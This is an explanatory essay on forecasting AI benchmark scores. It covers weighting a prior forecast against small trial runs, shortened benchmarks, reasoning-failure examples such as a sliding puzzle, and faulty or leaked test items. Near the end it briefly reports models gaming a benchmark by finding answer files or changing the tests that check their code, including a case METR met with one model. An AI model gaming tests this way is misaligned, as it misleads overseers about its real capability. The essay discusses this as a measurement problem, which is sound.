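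If models keep improving by 11 points every two years, they will need more than six years to match people at judging the size of a turn. This estimate is reasonable only if nobody trains models for the task. In the year o3 achieved its score on ARC-AGI-1, the same kind of calculation would have put that score more than 50 years away.

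## Combining a prior expectation with a trial run

A trial run on a few items is imprecise, so a forecaster has to decide how far to move from her prior expectation toward the trial result.

### How many test items a forecast is worth

She can compare the two by the standard deviation of their errors, called the spread here. If the errors are normally distributed, about two-thirds of them are smaller than one spread, and the spread is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error. GPT-5's mean absolute error of 14.8 points when forecasting scores from task descriptions would then imply a spread of about 18.5 points.

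The spread of a trial run, in percentage points, depends on the success rate P and the number of random items n:

spread = √(P × (100 − P) / n)

At a success rate of 50%, scores on seven items have a spread of about 19 points, so the forecast is about as informative as seven test items. The table converts other forecasting errors from earlier sections in the same way.

| Forecast | Spread | Random items with the same spread |
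|---|---|---|
| Average score of other tasks | 29 points | 3 |
| GPT-5, from a description | 18.5 points | 7 |
| GPT-5, when more than 50% confident | 12 points | 18 |
| A model's scores on five other benchmarks | 7 points | 54 |
| A developer's ladder of small models | 5 points | 100 |

These errors come from different benchmarks, and the third row rests on only 23 forecasts, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

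Running seven items from a finished multiple-choice benchmark costs almost nothing, so a forecast from a description adds little. But the forecast is more useful when the items don't exist yet, because it needs none and writing them can be expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students and lawyers annotated at an estimated cost of $2 million. At that price, seven contracts cost about $27,000.

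### Updating the forecast

Suppose the designer of the rental-contract benchmark forecasts a score of 40%, with a spread of 18.5 points. She then draws 20 contracts at random, and the model finds the contradiction in 14 of them, or 70%. The new estimate lies between the two figures:

new estimate = F + w × (T − F), where w = s² / (s² + v)

F is the forecast, T is the trial result, s is the forecast's spread and v is the square of the trial's spread. The calculation has four steps:

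1. The trial's squared spread is 70 × 30 / 20 = 105, so its spread is about 10 points.
2. The forecast's squared spread is 18.5², or about 342.
3. The weight w is 342 / (342 + 105), or about 0.77.
4. The new estimate is 40 + 0.77 × 30, or about 63%. Its spread is √(w × v), or about 9 points.

The forecast barely reduces the uncertainty, from 10 points to 9, but it pulls the estimate 7 points below the trial result.

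This formula fails if the model solves all 20 contracts, because the trial's spread is then zero. The forecast gets no weight, and the estimate is 100% with no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual error bars on a 20-question tool-use benchmark shrank to zero or extended past 100%. Those error bars rely on the central limit theorem (the CLT in their title), which works for large samples. In their simulations, intervals meant to contain the true success rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 items.

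Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which many statistics programs can calculate, or a beta distribution, a curve over all success rates from 0% to 100%. If every success rate seems equally likely before the trial run, the two numbers that set the curve's shape are the number of solved items plus 1 and the number of failed items plus 1.

A forecaster who does have an opinion can replace the two ones with a and b. With F and s written as fractions:

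a + b = F × (1 − F) / s² − 1, and a = F × (a + b)

For a forecast of 0.40 with a spread of 0.185, a + b is 6 and a is 2.4. This forecast is equivalent to her having already seen the model try six contracts and solve 2.4 of them. The earlier figure was seven because the two formulas differ slightly for small samples. After the trial, the count is 16.4 solved out of 26, or 63% again, with a 95% range from 44% to 80%. If the model had solved all 20, the estimate would be 22.4 out of 26, or 86%.

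The next table shows how the estimate would change if the model solved 70% of a smaller or larger trial.

| Contracts in the trial | Solved | New estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40% | 18.5 points |
| 10 | 7 | 59% | 12 points |
| 20 | 14 | 63% | 9 points |
| 50 | 35 | 67% | 6 points |
| 100 | 70 | 68% | 4.5 points |

When the trial has 100 contracts, the forecast moves the estimate by less than 2 points. Halving the trial's sampling error takes four times as many items, so a forecaster who needs an error of 2 points or less may as well run most benchmarks in full.

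### When the sample misleads

The calculation assumes that the designer chose the contracts at random, that the model's result on one contract doesn't help predict its result on another beyond its overall success rate, and that the full test will use the same harness as the trial. It also assumes that forecasts for tasks like hers miss by about 18.5 points. If her task is much stranger than the ones used to measure that error, she should use a larger spread for the prior, which gives the trial more weight.

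A biased sample does the most damage because adding more items chosen the same way doesn't correct the bias. Suppose the benchmark has 300 short contracts, of which the model solves 80%, and 200 long ones, of which it solves 20%. Its full score is 56%. The file lists the short contracts first, and the designer tests the first 20. She can expect 16 correct answers, which combine with her prior expectation to give an estimate of 71%. If she tests the first 100 instead, she can expect an estimate of 78% with a spread of only 4 points, so she would be more confident in an estimate that is further from the full score.

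She could avoid this by drawing at random from the whole file. Drawing 12 short contracts and 8 long ones, to match their shares of the benchmark, would be better still. This is stratified sampling, and here it reduces the trial's spread from 11 points to 9.

A trial is also less informative when its items are related. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of reading tests with several questions about one passage, where a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. In the contract benchmark, the 20 contracts might come from four landlords who each reuse a template five times. If results on contracts from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the 20 contracts are about as informative as seven unrelated ones. A designer who ignores this will give the trial roughly three times the weight it should have.

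### Estimating a full score from a few items

Researchers have tried to get more out of small samples by using older models' answers. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, estimated scores on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, from 100 of them. They had the results of 395 models and used three-quarters of these models to prepare the method:

1. Fit an item response model to the older models' answers, which gives each question a difficulty and a set of required abilities.
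2. Sort the questions into 100 groups with similar values and choose the most typical question from each.
3. Test the new model on these 100 questions, giving each question a weight proportional to the size of its group.
4. Use the answers to estimate the new model's abilities, predict its results on the untested questions, and combine this prediction with the weighted score.

The last step uses almost the same weighting as the contract example, with the item response prediction in place of the forecast. The average error was about 2 points, and it exceeded 4 points for only one of 99 test models, a very weak one. A plain random sample would need nearly 400 questions for an average error of 2 points on a model that scores 60%.

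Much of this gain may owe little to careful choice of questions. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, giving each method 50 items per new model. A simple method did better than most. It drew the items at random, then used regression on older models' results to predict the full score from the answers to those items. Its average error was 37% lower than that of a plain average over a random sample, while the best method from *tinyBenchmarks* reduced the error by 30%. Choosing the best of 10,000 random samples increased the reduction only to 42%.

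*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) also found that a better regression step improved existing methods, including the one from *tinyBenchmarks*.

These gains depend on the new model resembling the older ones. When Zhang and colleagues used weaker models to estimate the scores of the strongest, no earlier method consistently beat the plain average. Polo and colleagues had reported good results for the newest quarter of their models, though they warned that a rapid rise in capability could cause errors. The results probably differ because newer models aren't necessarily stronger.

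A method that Zhang and colleagues adapted from other areas of statistics did work. It uses older models' answers only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. Suppose a new model solves 70% of 20 random items from a benchmark of 500. A predictor based on the older models' answers predicts that it will solve 75% of those 20 items and 65% of the other 480. The sample was probably about 10 points too easy, so the method lowers the estimate to just over 60%. If the predictor underestimates both groups by the same amount, the error cancels out. But even this method's advantage shrank as the new models outperformed the old ones by more.

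Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks. They conclude that no number of items is always safe to remove, and that random sampling often remains competitive with more complicated methods. They also warn that a short test can preserve the overall ranking of models while reversing the order of two that are close together. For a new leading model, a forecaster is therefore safest combining a random or stratified sample with her own forecast, as above.

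### From one benchmark to a wider ability

A trial run on a sample of a benchmark's tasks reduces uncertainty about how a model will score on the whole benchmark, but it doesn't show how well the benchmark represents a wider ability. If a model finds contradictions in 90% of a benchmark designer's contracts, the designer still knows little about how it would do with handwritten amendments or with a tenant who describes the contract from memory.

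shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, argues that 90% on a benchmark rarely means success on 90% of the tasks in its name. Designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to collect and quick to check automatically. Developers then find the simplest ways to raise the score, and these often turn out not to require the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure.

Failures are also hard to generalise from. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (Kaj Sotala, 2025) collects simple tasks that leading models got wrong. Sotala considered these failures strong evidence that, without a further breakthrough, language models won't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can deal with new problems about as broadly as people can.

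One task was a sliding puzzle on a three-by-three board with six named tiles and three empty squares:

```
Start                      Target
Sun    Leaf    (empty)     Snake    Star     Flower
Bell   Snake   Star        (empty)  Sun      (empty)
(empty) Flower (empty)     Leaf     (empty)  Bell
```

A tile can move only up, down, left or right into an empty square, and the solver has to find the smallest number of moves. The answer is 15, because the tiles have to travel at least that many squares in total (two for the Sun, three for the Leaf, three for the Bell, two for the Snake, two for the Star and three for the Flower) and a solution of that length exists.

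Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 all failed. In Claude's solution, tiles disappeared and came back. The other four each moved a tile diagonally. GPT-4.5's answer also gave 30 moves as the minimum. But when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general and then gave it the same board, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution.

### Whether success should count

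Sotala added that if later models solved all his tasks, this would provide "zero evidence" about their ability to reach AGI. This seems to break a basic rule of probability. A person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs she would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, so if failure on the tasks would lower her belief that the models can reach AGI, success must raise it.

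Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that language models can reach AGI without a breakthrough. If they can, she gives a current model a 90% chance of solving the puzzle, and if they can't, a 60% chance. Her overall estimate that the model will solve it is therefore 75%.

| Result | How likely she thought it was | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves the puzzle | 75% | 60% |
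| The model fails | 25% | 20% |

The average is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50, which is her starting belief. Failure lowers her belief by 30 points and success raises it by only 10, because she already expected success. Sotala called the failures surprising, so he could reasonably treat success as much weaker evidence than failure. But if both results came from the same test, success would still be some evidence.

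His reason is that companies can train models on any task they read about, and he was sure that models trained on his would have no difficulty with it. If a trained model would solve the puzzle 98% of the time whether or not language models can reach AGI, a success leaves the belief at 50%. His position is therefore consistent, but a failure should also leave the belief unchanged, because its probability is 2% in both cases.

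Training on the post can't explain every later success, though. Commenters reported that o3, o4-mini-high and o1 all found the 15-move answer, and OpenAI had released o1 before Sotala wrote the post. To find the answer, o1 wrote and ran a search program. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the same kind of search, apparently without running it, and answered 23. So the original result depended partly on which models Sotala had tried and whether they used code.

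His list is also a biased sample, because he collected surprising failures rather than drawing simple tasks at random. After reading arguments in the comments and considering how models could learn to check their own work, he lowered his confidence that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture from 70% to 30% at most.

New test questions answer part of his objection. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* replies that so many test questions have leaked into training data that researchers need randomised tests. For the sliding puzzle, a program can shuffle the tiles, rename them and calculate the shortest solution, so a model can't have memorised the answer to a new board.

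Even if the boards are new, a developer may have trained the model on thousands of other sliding puzzles. Sotala claimed that models would keep failing at simple tasks they hadn't trained for, so a fair test needs new kinds of task. Someone could write 50 of them, keep them private, and have people predict how many the next model will solve on its first attempt. If Sotala expected a low score and the model did well, his reason for ignoring success wouldn't apply. As the same commenter pointed out, it would still be hard to prove that a task is new to a model, because models train on so much of what people have written.

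### Checking the measurement before scoring the forecast

When a result differs from a forecast, the measurement may be wrong. Four kinds of fault are common enough to check for every time.

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. In February, OpenAI had published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59% of those problems (about 82, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI has also audited SWE-bench Pro, a similar but newer benchmark, so newer benchmarks still need to be checked for faulty problems.

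Checking only the failed items introduces another bias, because it can find correct answers that the scorer rejected but not wrong answers that the scorer accepted. A forecaster should check a random sample of both failed and passed items.

If the maintainers fix a benchmark's faults, they have in effect made a new test. Ling and colleagues distinguish shortening a benchmark, which should reproduce the original score, from repairing it, which may change the scores and rankings. A forecast made for the old version should be scored on that version, with the result on the repaired version reported alongside.

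Leaked answers can inflate a model's score. If a model has memorised a fifth of the items and can solve half of the rest, it scores 60% instead of 50%. An OpenAI audit found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems in training. Forecasters can look for leaks by checking whether the score drops on items written after the model's training data end, or on old items with changed names and numbers. A drop doesn't prove a leak, because the new items may be harder. Giving both sets to an older model whose training ended before either came out helps to check this.

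GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 points because the harnesses differ. Ling and colleagues recommend using the same prompts, settings, judges and harness in the trial run and the full test. A trial run at low reasoning effort is poor evidence about a full test at high effort, even if the trial includes many items.

A model can earn a point by cheating, for example by finding the answer file or changing the tests that check its code. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Leaving out the 20 tasks it cheated on gives 50 out of 80, or about 63%. METR ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, so it published three values for the model's time horizon and didn't consider the figures robust. Forecasters who hadn't agreed in advance on how to count cheating could each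 choose the value closest to their own prediction.

### What to write down before the test

Most of these disputes are easier to settle before anyone knows the result. For the contract benchmark, the designer's record could look like this:

1. **Forecast:** 40%, with a spread of 18.5 points. If she also wants to draw a conclusion about legal reasoning in general, she writes down how far a high score would raise that belief and how far a low score would lower it.
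2. **Baseline:** the average score on similar legal benchmarks, or the previous model's score if there is one.
3. **Harness:** the exact model version, prompt, tools, reasoning setting, number of attempts and spending limit.
4. **Cutoff date:** the last day on which she looked at new information, the date the model's training data end, and the deadline for results that count.
5. **Scoring rule:** the benchmark version, the treatment of faulty items, cheating and unreadable answers, and the measure of error, such as the distance in percentage points.
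6. **Trial run:** 20 contracts, drawn at random in proportion to the numbers of short and long ones. She fixes the number in advance, so that she can't stop as soon as the result agrees with her forecast.
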